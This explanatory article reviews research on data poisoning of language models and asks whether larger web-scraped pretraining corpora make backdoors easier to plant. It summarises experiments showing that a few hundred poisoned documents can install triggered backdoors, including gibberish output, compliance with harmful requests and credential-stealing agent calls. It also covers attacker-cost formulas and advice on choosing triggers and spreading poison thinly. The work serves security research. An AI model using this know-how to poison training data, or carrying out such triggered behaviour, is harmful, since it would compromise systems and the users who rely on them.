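# Do larger web-scraped training corpora make data poisoning easier or harder?

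## What are the two sides arguing about?

A large language model learns by predicting text, most of which comes from the public web, where anyone can edit an encyclopedia, comment on a news article or publish a site. Data poisoning means placing text where a model's developer will collect it, to change how the model behaves. The collections of text, known as corpora, have grown to trillions of words, and researchers disagree about whether this growth makes poisoning easier or harder. Some argue that a larger corpus is safer because any one person's text makes up a smaller part of it. Others argue that it is easier to poison because it draws on more places where outsiders can write, while an attacker needs hardly more text than before.

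### How a web corpus is made

Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and average roughly three-quarters of a word in English. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model picks up its general abilities by predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of mostly web text. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on its answers. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, point out that developers often check post-training data by hand, but pretraining corpora are too big for anyone to verify. The argument about corpus size is therefore mostly about pretraining.

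Few developers disclose how they build their corpora, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the document counts at each step. The team extracted the text from 104 releases of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which gave them 252.6 billion documents. They then used simple rules to remove pages from known spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English. This left about 38.8 billion documents, and deduplication, the removal of exact and near copies, cut them to 9.7 billion. Finally, a small classifier scored every document for quality within its topic, and the team used the scores to decide which documents to drop and which to repeat, up to seven times for the best. The final mix drew on 3.15 billion web documents, which supplied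 4.51 trillion of its 5.93 trillion tokens. Scientific papers and computer code made up most of the rest.

So about one crawled document in eighty reached the model. That ratio is not a good estimate of a planted text's chances, because a large part of any crawl consists of the same pages fetched repeatedly, and a planted text need not resemble the average page. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes another English corpus built from Common Crawl, where removing exact copies, before most of the other filtering, cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. These counts also show that the size of a corpus depends partly on the developer's choices. A developer can enlarge one by crawling more sites, returning to the same sites later, loosening the filters or repeating good documents, and these choices may not have the same effect on an attacker's chances.

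### What an attacker may want

Of poisoners' three broad aims, the one researchers have studied most in language models is planting a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd string of characters. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant three such behaviours: producing gibberish, repeating the model's private instructions, and complying with a harmful request that the model would otherwise refuse. Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger.

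Belief manipulation needs no trigger. The attacker wants to shift what the model tells everyone who asks about some subject. Zhang and colleagues give two examples: a model that always prefers HP printers to Epson printers, and one that says the Yangtze is longer than the Nile.

The last aim is untargeted degradation, which means making the model worse overall. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this availability poisoning in its classification of attacks on machine learning. It notes that developers can usually detect the damage, because standard performance measures drop, and that one simple method may require a large percentage of poisoned samples. The gibberish backdoor is not an attack of this kind, because the model fails only when the trigger is present, although researchers call it a "denial-of-service" attack.

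The three aims may require very different amounts of poisoned text, so an answer about corpus size for one aim may not apply to another. A backdoor can use a trigger that hardly occurs anywhere else on the web. A false claim about rivers has to compete with everything else written about rivers, and general sabotage has to outweigh much of the corpus.

### Why a large corpus looked safe

Until recently, studies of pretraining poisoning described the attacker's power as a percentage of the corpus. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues let the attacker control 0.1% of the corpus, or one billion tokens for every trillion. Using a percentage seems natural because training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over the whole corpus, so the influence of any body of text should depend on its share of the total.

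If the attacker really does need a fixed share, large corpora are very well protected. Take a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, which is no longer exceptional: *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports a model trained on 20.7 trillion. The attacker's 0.1% comes to

0.001 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 10,000,000,000 tokens.

Ten billion tokens is about 2.7 times all the English-language Wikipedia and Wikibooks text that Ettinger and colleagues had available. At 1,680 tokens per document, the attacker has to get about six million poisoned documents past the crawler and the filters. For the 100-billion-token corpus that Zhang and colleagues used, the same 0.1% is only 100 million tokens, or about 60,000 documents. A lower percentage reduces the number of poisoned tokens needed but doesn't change the trend. At 0.001%, the attacker needs 100 million tokens for the 10-trillion-token corpus, and still needs ten times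 as many whenever the corpus grows tenfold.

But researchers had used the percentage to set up experiments and had not established that attacks depend on it. Zhang and colleagues trained models of every size on the same number of tokens. When the corpus size is fixed, the poison rate (the poisoned share of the corpus) and the poison count (the number of poisoned documents) rise and fall together, so researchers cannot tell from such an experiment which one the attack depends on. Anthropic, the AI company, has since called the percentage assumption unrealistic, arguing that it implies volumes of poisoned data that would probably never exist.

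### The argument that growth helps the attacker

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration that included Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They write in their discussion that attacks "do not become harder as models scale up; instead, they become easier". They reason that the attack surface (all the places where an outsider can write text that may end up in training) grows in proportion to the corpus, while the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant.

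The two premises are not equally well supported. The premise that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant rests on experiments in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor at every size tested. The premise that the attack surface grows with the corpus is an inference. Souly and colleagues put the poisoned documents directly into the training data, so their experiments did not test whether such documents would get through a crawler or a filter. NIST describes the scale and diversity of scraped data as a "large potential attack surface", which is a weaker claim than saying that the surface grows in step with the corpus.

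Critics of the argument have three replies available, and each bears on a different part of it.

A fixed amount of poison may be diluted, and so have less effect, as the clean text around it grows. Souly and colleagues raise this concern, but they also observe that larger models learn more from each example. Since developers tend to train larger models on larger corpora, the two effects may offset each other. Under a common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal training, developers train a model on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so a model with 500 billion parameters gets 10 trillion tokens. In this debate, a larger corpus therefore often means a larger model too, and separating their effects takes some care.

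Another reply is that defenders will find the poison. Anthropic describes poisoning as "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned text before the defender inspects the corpus and the trained model. But it is unclear whether a larger corpus helps the defender. NIST warns that poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult to find, and reports that methods for cleaning training data work better when the poison makes up a relatively large fraction of the data. A few hundred poisoned documents become a smaller fraction of the corpus as it grows. If the attacker needs only a fixed number, the growth that was expected to dilute the poison may also make it harder to find.

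The remaining reply comes from Anthropic, which argues that attackers' main obstacle was getting any text they control into a training corpus, rather than the number of examples they could insert. The company observes that an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make that page longer. For years, researchers paid little attention to the problem of access. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) complained that a vast literature assumed the attacker could already modify the dataset, then studied effects and defences. If access is the main obstacle, the finding that few documents suffice changes the attacker's prospects less than it seems to.

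### The attacker's effort as a formula

The sides are partly talking past each other, since one is counting documents in the corpus and the other is asking how documents get there. A short formula connects the two. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, observe that an attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the final corpus, when each attempt succeeds with probability p, must make n / p attempts. Multiplying by the cost of one attempt, c, gives the total:

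effort = n × c / p

Here n is the number of poisoned documents needed for the behaviour to show up in the finished model, after any later training by the developer. The cost c, in money or time, covers writing one text and placing it somewhere. The inclusion probability p is the chance that one planted text ends up in the corpus. Graf and colleagues treat it as the product of three chances: that the page accepts text from outsiders, that the crawler and the text extraction preserve what the attacker wrote, and that the text passes the filters. The attacker has little direct control over any of the three, which depend on site owners, the crawler's operator and the model's developer.

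Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents, one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and each attempt costs ten cents (these numbers are invented). The attacker must make 25,000 attempts and spend $2,500. If only one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, the attacker still needs 250 documents but must spend $250,000.

Each of the three replies affects a term in the formula. Dilution would raise n. Filters that catch poison before training would lower p, as would anything else that keeps planted text out of a crawl. Websites that are harder to post on would raise c. If the developer weakens the planted behaviour after training, the attacker needs a larger n.

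The answer to the main question depends on how each term changes as the corpus grows. If moving from a smaller corpus to a larger one multiplies n by a, c by b and p by q, it multiplies the attacker's effort by a × b / q. The effort falls only if a is smaller than q / b, which means that **the number of documents needed must grow more slowly than p / c**. The ratio p / c is the expected number of documents that the attacker gets into the corpus per unit of effort. The table shows examples for a corpus that grows tenfold, again with invented numbers.

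| Case | n | c | p | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker needs a fixed percentage; access does not change | × 10 | × 1 | × 1 | × 10 |
| The attacker needs a fixed number; access does not change | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Fixed number; planted text gets in twice as often | × 1 | × 1 | × 2 | × 0.5 |
| Fixed number; planted text gets in half as often | × 1 | × 1 | × 0.5 | × 2 |
| The number needed triples; planted text gets in twice as often | × 3 | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.5 |

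The second row is awkward for Souly and colleagues' conclusion. Even if the requirement is exactly constant, poisoning a larger corpus gets neither harder nor easier unless p or c also changes. An attacker who needs a few hundred documents could already choose among millions of pages, so a wider attack surface helps only if some of the extra places are cheaper to write on, or if text placed on them is more likely to be collected and kept. That could well happen, for example when a developer starts crawling forums that it used to skip. But poisoning could also get harder if the developer of a larger corpus filters more strictly.

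The formula treats every attempt as requiring the same resources and being equally likely to succeed, but a sensible attacker would start with the most promising sites. It also treats n and p as independent, which they may not be. Deduplication would remove most of a thousand identical texts, and a thousand similar ones might draw a moderator's attention, so p could fall as the attacker plants more. That would hinder an attacker who needs millions of documents far more than one who needs a few hundred.

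## Does a larger corpus require more poisoned documents?

Researchers have measured the number of documents, n, more directly than the other two terms in the attacker's effort. In the largest test, published in October 2025, Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the amount of clean text, and checked whether the backdoor still worked. If attackers need to poison a fixed share of the corpus, a number of documents that is just enough for a small corpus should fail in one twenty times as large.

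### Training 72 models from scratch

The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on a Chinchilla-optimal corpus of 20 tokens per parameter (12, 40, 140 and 260 billion tokens). Because the larger models also had larger corpora, the team trained the two smallest models on half and double the optimal amount as well, to test the effect of extra clean text at a fixed model size. For each of these eight pairings of model and corpus, the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They ran every combination with three different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run), for a total of 72 models.

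The backdoor was the gibberish attack that Zhang and colleagues had used earlier. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it in a model that had only been pretrained. They could not do that with a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, because a model that has not yet learned to refuse will continue a harmful text with or without a trigger.

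To measure gibberish, the team used perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and perplexity summarises how probable the tokens in a piece of text were. If the text has T tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T )

A model choosing each token from 40 equally likely options would have a perplexity of 40. Coherent text has a low perplexity because most of its tokens are fairly predictable, while random text has a high one. The team had each model continue the openings of 300 texts from outside its training data, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexities of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

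With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens.

For the 600-million-parameter model, this is a poison rate of

420,000 / 12,000,000,000 = 0.0035%,

and for the 13-billion-parameter model it is

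420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%.

The poisoned share fell by a factor of about 22, but the attack was no weaker. In Anthropic's charts for the 250-document runs, the effect was weakest in the smallest model, although poison made up the largest share of its corpus. The trigger raised that model's perplexity by about 240, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length.

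According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the 2025 International AI Safety Report highlights this result as evidence against the intuition that larger datasets dilute the risk of poisoning.

### How constant is "near-constant"?

Souly and colleagues tested only three poison counts, so their final results give only a range for the number of poisoned documents required. In all eight pairings, 100 were too few and 250 were enough. The requirement could therefore have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the corpus grew by a factor of 43, from 6 billion tokens to 260 billion. If the requirement rises as a power of corpus size, it could increase by at most about 75% for every tenfold growth in the corpus. If it were a fixed percentage of the corpus, it would increase by 900%.

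Even the steepest growth within those limits would not help defenders much. If it continued up to a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 600 poisoned documents, compared with six million if the attack required poisoning 0.1% of the corpus. That corpus is 38 times larger than any in the experiment, and nobody has tested whether the trend continues that far.

The training curves are more precise than the final results. Because the poison was spread evenly, they show roughly how many poisoned documents each model had processed when the backdoor appeared. In Anthropic's charts, it appeared after about 150 to 250 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, 100 to 200 for the 2-billion-parameter model, and 100 to 125 for the two largest. So the number needed seems, if anything, to have fallen slightly as models and corpora grew together. For the two smallest models, it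 was about the same whether they trained on half the optimal amount of text, the optimal amount, or double it.

The comparison at a fixed model size is the most relevant to the question about corpora, but it covers only a fourfold range of corpus sizes. Across the full 43-fold range, the models grew too, and their ability to learn from fewer examples may have offset the dilution. This possibility matters little if a developer always enlarges the model along with the corpus, but it matters a lot if the developer trains the same small model on more and more clean text, because dilution would then increase without a larger model to offset it.

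### Separating the count from the share

Training a model from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every mixture of clean and poisoned text, so for finer tests Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia 6.9B, whose developers had released saved copies from many stages of its training. They also changed the backdoor so that the trigger would make the model switch from English to German instead of producing gibberish. Switching languages requires the model to produce coherent text, which is closer to what a serious attacker might want.

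At each training step, a model processes a batch of texts, here 1,024, and adjusts its parameters once. The team resumed training from the halfway point for 300 steps and varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5% by changing how many texts in a poisoned batch were poisoned and how often such batches came up. When they plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned texts the model had processed, the runs largely overlapped, despite the fiftyfold range in poison rate. At a lower rate, the model needed about the same number of poisoned texts, but it took more steps and processed more clean text before encountering them.

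The one exception was that poisoning the model took more texts when they made up 50% of each poisoned batch than when they made up 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model has to make a certain number of successive adjustments in response to poison, however many poisoned texts contribute to each one. For example, about 1,000 poisoned texts would fill 10% of ten batches and produce ten adjustments, but at 50% they would fit into two batches and produce only two.

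The authors present this as a hypothesis. If it is right, spreading poisoned documents thinly is an efficient way to use them. A few hundred in a very large corpus would nearly all fall into different batches, and each would produce its own adjustment to the model. Enlarging the corpus further would not change that. The hypothesis does not explain why the clean batches in between do not undo these adjustments.

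Another Pythia experiment tested whether clean text before the poison makes a model harder to poison. The team took copies of the model saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches and trained each on up to ten batches of pure poison, with the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) held constant. All three copies had a high attack success rate after four batches, so quadrupling the earlier clean training made no clear difference. Four full batches contain about 4,100 poisoned texts, many more than 250. Packing poisoned texts this tightly is therefore inefficient, as the hypothesis would predict, and the figure of 250 is specific to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison.

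Clean text *after* the poison did matter. The attack success rate slowly declined as the team continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the team tested only three mixtures, too few for them to infer a rule. In the main experiment, poison kept arriving until the end of training, so the models never went through a long clean stretch.

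### Raising the clean data a hundredfold

Fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a much smaller dataset, takes little enough compute that researchers can vary the amount of clean data over a wider range. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Each dataset contained some poisoned examples, an equal number of examples in which the assistant refused harmful requests without the trigger, and a variable number of harmless instructions. They raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 and ran each setting five times. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples.

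The team found the same result when it fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public service, both in the experiment on harmful requests and in the one on switching to German. In the German experiment, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total.

The size of the dataset did have a small effect, and the authors estimated it by having a program search for simple equations that fit the results. For Llama, with n poisoned examples in a dataset of D examples, the program found

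attack success rate = 0.86 × D^(−(0.86^n))

By this equation, an attacker who wants the backdoor to work 80% of the time needs about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The requirement grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size D. For the Pythia experiments, the search produced an equation that does not include dataset size. Souly and colleagues warn that many equations could fit the same points, and that small changes to the data might have produced different ones. The equations therefore summarize the tested range reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to corpora many times larger.

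Some training choices mattered more than the amount of clean data. In the GPT-3.5-Turbo experiments with 1,000 examples, reducing the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples required from 20 to 90. An attacker planting text on the web does not know which learning rate a developer will use, so they cannot work out exactly how many examples to plant. The order of the data also mattered, and the attack on Llama worked best when the poison was spread evenly through the dataset. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples, but poison at the beginning mostly lost its effect during the clean training that followed.

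In these experiments, the clean data that grew a hundredfold consisted of harmless instructions, which did not conflict with the planted behaviour. The refused harmful requests, which were relevant to that behaviour, always matched the poisoned examples in number. The experiments therefore show that a large amount of unrelated text does little to weaken a backdoor, but not what happens when the extra text contradicts what the attacker is trying to teach.

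### What other teams have found

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether installing a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. The team, which had no authors in common with Souly's, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to act as a software agent that steals the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. Across 161 training runs, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted the backdoor as installed if the model made the malicious call on at least 90% of requests containing the trigger.

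No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when poison made up nearly half of the training data. Success became common above about 1,000 examples. The poisoned share of the data was a much worse predictor of success. When it was 25% to 35%, 22 of 48 runs succeeded, but at 35% to 45% only 6 of 17 did. Results also varied considerably with the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in their seed had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%.

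This is good evidence that a large share of poisoned examples is not enough when the count is low, but weaker evidence that a sufficient count works however small its share. The largest clean set had only 3,181 examples, so 750 poisoned examples always made up at least 19% of the data. No experiment in the sweep tested anything close to a few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of billions. Pallakonda and colleagues also limit their conclusions to one model size and one kind of attack.

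Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, tested much smaller shares of poisoned data and found that poisoning required a minimum number of poisoned examples and that the clean data also had an effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on lists of numbers. The poisoned lists contained no German, but they came from a copy of the model instructed to answer only in German, and they were always paired with requests from a user named Michael. After training, the model sometimes answered Michael in German and everyone else in English.

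Among 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect. With 500, the model answered Michael in German 18% of the time, and with 1,500 it did so 70% of the time. The same percentage of poisoned lists could work well in a large dataset and fail completely in a small one, as expected if the number of poisoned lists determines the effect.

But close to the minimum, the amount of clean data mattered too. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, the highest rates of German answers in two runs were 10% and 24%. With 200,000 clean lists, they were 0% and 2%. With 1,500 poisoned lists, Clarke and colleagues saw no such collapse, even among 400,000 clean ones. Apparently, an attack with three times the minimum number of poisoned lists can still work with an amount of clean data that would make an attack at the minimum fail. This fits a requirement that rises slowly with dataset size better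 than a strictly constant one, though there were only two runs per setting, and the signal in the number lists is much fainter than a page of gibberish. In these experiments, the backdoor also needed a certain amount of clean data to work at all.

Clarke and colleagues noticed that the decline began once batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. This cannot be a general limit, because the backdoor still worked in the 13-billion-parameter model, where the great majority of batches contained no poisoned documents. That model's corpus had 250 of them, or one for every billion tokens.

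### Does 250 documents suffice for a harmful backdoor?

All of the pretraining evidence for the number 250 comes from attacks that make a model output gibberish. Anthropic acknowledges that the same pattern may not hold for behaviours such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that the result does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex data-stealing behaviour in one of the most advanced models.

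An October 2026 experiment suggests that the number can be far higher. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text that included poisoned documents. These described a rule linking a trigger to a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The team then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test request and counted the requests where at least one attempt contained the malicious command. Most runs used a fixed percentage of poison, but some used a fixed number of poisoned documents. The table shows the results of the fixed-number runs for a trigger made of rare characters, after all post-training.

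| Model | Corpus (tokens) | 250 documents | 2,500 documents | 50,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0% | not tested | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | not tested | 1.4% | 0.8% |

With a different trigger, an ordinary-looking file path, 250 documents had no effect at any of the three sizes. The documents were shorter than the gibberish ones, but that does not explain the difference. At about 200 tokens each, 250 of them contained only 50,000 tokens. The 2,500-document runs contained about 500,000 tokens of poison, more than the 420,000 in the successful gibberish attack, yet the backdoor fired on at most 1.4% of requests.

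Souly and colleagues measured their gibberish backdoor directly after pretraining, while Hu and colleagues measured theirs after several further stages of clean training, so it would be wrong to call this a failed replication. A zero in the table could mean that the model never learned the behaviour, or that it learned the behaviour and then lost it. Both outcomes are equally bad for an attacker, who needs n to be large enough for the backdoor to work in the finished model. But only the first would count against the theory that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough to *plant* a backdoor.

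It is also unclear from the table whether this harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the backdoor was much stronger in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one, although poison made up a smaller share of the corpus. This is evidence against a fixed percentage, but the same number of documents had almost no effect in the 4-billion-parameter model, so a fixed number does not fit well either. Each result comes from a single run, and such runs vary greatly. When Hu and colleagues trained the largest model three times with 0.1% poison and the same kind of trigger, the results ranged from 3.8% to 20%. Researchers would need to repeat the fixed-count runs several times at each size to learn how the amount of poison needed for this behaviour grows.

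The claim that the number of poisoned documents needed is constant and the claim that it is about 250 need separate evidence. A dangerous behaviour could require tens of thousands of poisoned documents, and that number could still stay the same as the corpus grows. A larger corpus would then give no extra protection, but the attack would be difficult at every corpus size. The experiments are even less informative about belief manipulation, because neither Souly and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tried to change what a model says about a subject that many clean documents also discuss.

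### The gap between the experiments and real training

The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens. The corpus that Ettinger and colleagues describe for Olmo 3 is more than 20 times as large, and the 20.7 trillion tokens reported for JoyAI-LLM Flash are about 80 times as many. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed constant across a 43-fold range of corpus sizes, so a sudden change just beyond that range would be surprising. But the gap between the largest corpus tested and the largest corpora is, in proportion, about as wide as the whole range tested.

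Developers also train many models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one. Souly and colleagues tested no more than 40 tokens per parameter, whereas a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens would get about 770. Larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may be what has offset dilution so far. If so, the number of poisoned documents needed might start to rise when the corpus grows but the model does not. Existing results at a fixed model size cover only a fourfold change in corpus size, which is too narrow a range to rule this out.

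Real training data is also less evenly mixed. Poisoned pages from a single campaign might all enter the corpus through one crawl. Hu and colleagues also note that developers increasingly add a stage after the main part of pretraining in which they give high-quality data more weight. If that stage contains no poison, the model finishes with a long period of clean training, which weakened the backdoor in the Pythia experiments. If the poison passes for high-quality text, the developer may train the model on it repeatedly at this late stage. Experiments that spread the poison evenly could therefore overestimate or underestimate the attacker's chances.

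Finally, all of these experiments measured only n and in effect set the inclusion probability p to 1. This assumption favors the attacker in the gibberish attack, because long runs of random characters are an obvious target for the simple rules developers use to clean web text.

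## Why might a fixed number of documents be enough?

It is not obvious how 250 poisoned documents could affect a model trained on 260 billion tokens as much as one trained on 12 billion. One explanation is that clean documents weaken a backdoor only if they are relevant to it. If the trigger is a string that occurs nowhere else on the web, only the poisoned documents contain evidence about what should follow it, even if a trillion tokens about other subjects are added.

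### A model with one weight for the trigger

The simplest model that works this way is a classifier that adds up weighted features of a text and turns the total into a probability. Suppose it chooses between normal output and the attacker's output, and one feature, x, is 1 if the text contains the trigger and 0 if not. The probability of the attacker's output is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s + w × x)))

where w is the weight on the trigger and s is the total from all the other features. After each example, training changes every weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the error on that example changes with the weight. If the error is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct output, the gradient on w is

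(p − y) × x

where y is 1 if the example shows the attacker's output and 0 if it shows normal output.

Every clean example has x = 0, so its gradient on w is zero. Only the poisoned examples change w, and each one raises it by the learning rate times (1 − p). The size of the corpus does not appear in this calculation.

Suppose the trigger initially produces the attacker's output with a probability of 1% (s = −4.6) and the learning rate is 0.1. The probability reaches 50% after about 55 poisoned examples and 90% after about 160. The number of clean examples in between, whether a thousand or a billion, makes no difference as long as they don't change s.

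But s may change, because clean examples can make the classifier more confident in normal output generally, even though they cannot change w. If a hundred times as much clean data lowered the starting probability from 1% to 0.01%, the attacker would need about 100 poisoned examples to reach even odds, rather than 55. The number required would then grow with the logarithm of the amount of clean data, which is very slow but not quite constant.

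### When clean text contains the trigger too

Now suppose that m poisoned examples and k clean ones contain the trigger, and that the clean ones show normal output. Each poisoned example pushes w up in proportion to 1 − p, and each clean one pushes it down in proportion to p. The pushes balance when m × (1 − p) = k × p, which gives

p = m / (m + k)

The classifier produces each output in proportion to how often that output follows the trigger in the training data. With m = 250 poisoned documents and k = 0 clean documents containing the trigger, the probability of the attacker's output approaches 1 at any corpus size. With k = 10,000, it is 250 / 10,250, or 2.4%. Doubling the corpus would normally double k as well, which would lower the probability to 1.2%. To bring it back to 2.4%, the attacker would have to double the number of poisoned documents. So an attacker who uses a common trigger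 needs to poison a fixed percentage of the documents that contain the trigger, rather than a fixed percentage of the whole corpus.

A trigger phrase that is rare enough to work in a small corpus can be too common in a large one. The table compares a made-up string with a phrase that occurs in one clean document per million, assuming 250 poisoned documents in each case. The largest corpus has about as many web documents as the Olmo 3 mix.

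| Clean documents | Made-up string | Phrase in one document per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | k = 0, p near 100% | k = 10, p = 96% |
| 250 million | k = 0, p near 100% | k = 250, p = 50% |
| 3.15 billion | k = 0, p near 100% | k = 3,150, p = 7% |

Unused strings are unlikely to run out as the web grows. There are about 1.7 × 10²¹ sequences of fifteen lowercase letters, hundreds of millions of times the number of tokens in the Olmo 3 mix.

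Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether real language models also reproduce proportions in this way. He trained models from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would give each solution half the probability. When all the wrong solutions followed one consistent false rule, models with up to 86 million parameters gave the correct ones 47% to 49%, counting only comparisons between solutions of equal length. Models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters gave them 49% to 51%.

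Shares matched frequency less closely when the errors were random. The correct solutions then got 59% in the 86-million-parameter model, and they got more than their frequency implied even when each one competed with four different errors. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a solution, also got somewhat less than its frequency implied. But consistent falsehoods mostly got about the share that their frequency implied, and attackers design their documents to be consistent.

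### What the one-weight model leaves out

Training a language model averages the gradients of all the texts in a batch, so one poisoned text among 1,024 contributes 1/1,024 of the average. This share depends on the size of the batch, not the size of the corpus. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, fine-tuned three small models that summarize computer code. With a poison rate of 0.1%, the average attack success rate fell from more than 80% with a batch size of 1 to less than 5% with a batch size of 32. Averaging may not be the only cause, because larger batches also mean fewer adjustments to the model, and Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack's success depends on how many times the model is adjusted in response to poison.

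The optimizer, which converts gradients into weight changes, can offset the averaging of gradients across a batch. Adam, a widely used optimizer, divides each weight's adjustment by a measure of the recent size of its gradients. A weight whose gradient has been zero for thousands of batches therefore gets a large adjustment from the next poisoned text, almost regardless of how many clean texts are in the batch.

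Weight decay makes poisoning harder. Many developers use it to shrink every weight slightly at each training step, including weights whose gradient is zero. If each step removes one part in 100,000, a weight with zero gradient loses about 63% of its value over 100,000 steps without poisoned documents. Spreading the same poisoned documents through a larger corpus usually puts more steps between them, so corpus size can matter even when no clean document contains the trigger.

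The one-weight model's biggest simplification is giving the trigger its own weight. A language model represents the trigger with tokens and internal features that it also uses for other text, so clean training can disturb a backdoor even when the trigger never appears. This may be why the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly faded during further clean training, whereas it would never have faded in the one-weight model without weight decay.

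Rarity is also a matter of degree, because a trigger can share features with clean data. Wang and colleagues' standard trigger was a line of code that never runs, made up of ordinary programming tokens. When they varied one word in it, rarer words tended to work better. The correlation was moderate in one of the three models and small in the other two, and in one of those two it was not statistically significant. Words absent from the training data did better than average in 17 of 18 tests. The amount of clean data still had some effect, since 20 poisoned examples with the standard trigger usually worked among 300,000 examples but rarely among 454,000.

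### Proofs for simpler models

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, proved a constant-count result for classifiers four years before the experiments on language models. They define memorization capacity as the number of extra groups of inputs, absent from the clean data, that a type of model can label in any way without changing its answers on clean data. If the capacity for inputs containing the trigger is at least one, an attacker can succeed with a number of poisoned examples on the order of

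(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is, ε is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, and δ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. If the capacity is zero, no backdoor that meets the paper's definition is possible.

The proof makes the strong assumption that the learner finds a model with no errors on its training data, including the poisoned examples. Such a learner cannot ignore an example just because it is rare, so the assumption rules out most dilution. The number of poisoned examples in the theorem also grows with the flexibility of the model. For a linear classifier, V is the number of features plus one, and for a model with billions of parameters the formula would probably give a number far above 250. This is consistent with the experiments,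 because the theorem gives a sufficient number and an attacker may need fewer. But the theorem doesn't explain why larger language models needed no more poison than smaller ones.

A later paper, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), examines which triggers are best. It treats inputs as points in space and a trigger as a shift in some direction, and proves that the best direction is the one in which clean data vary least. It does not establish when an attack can succeed as the poisoned share shrinks towards zero.

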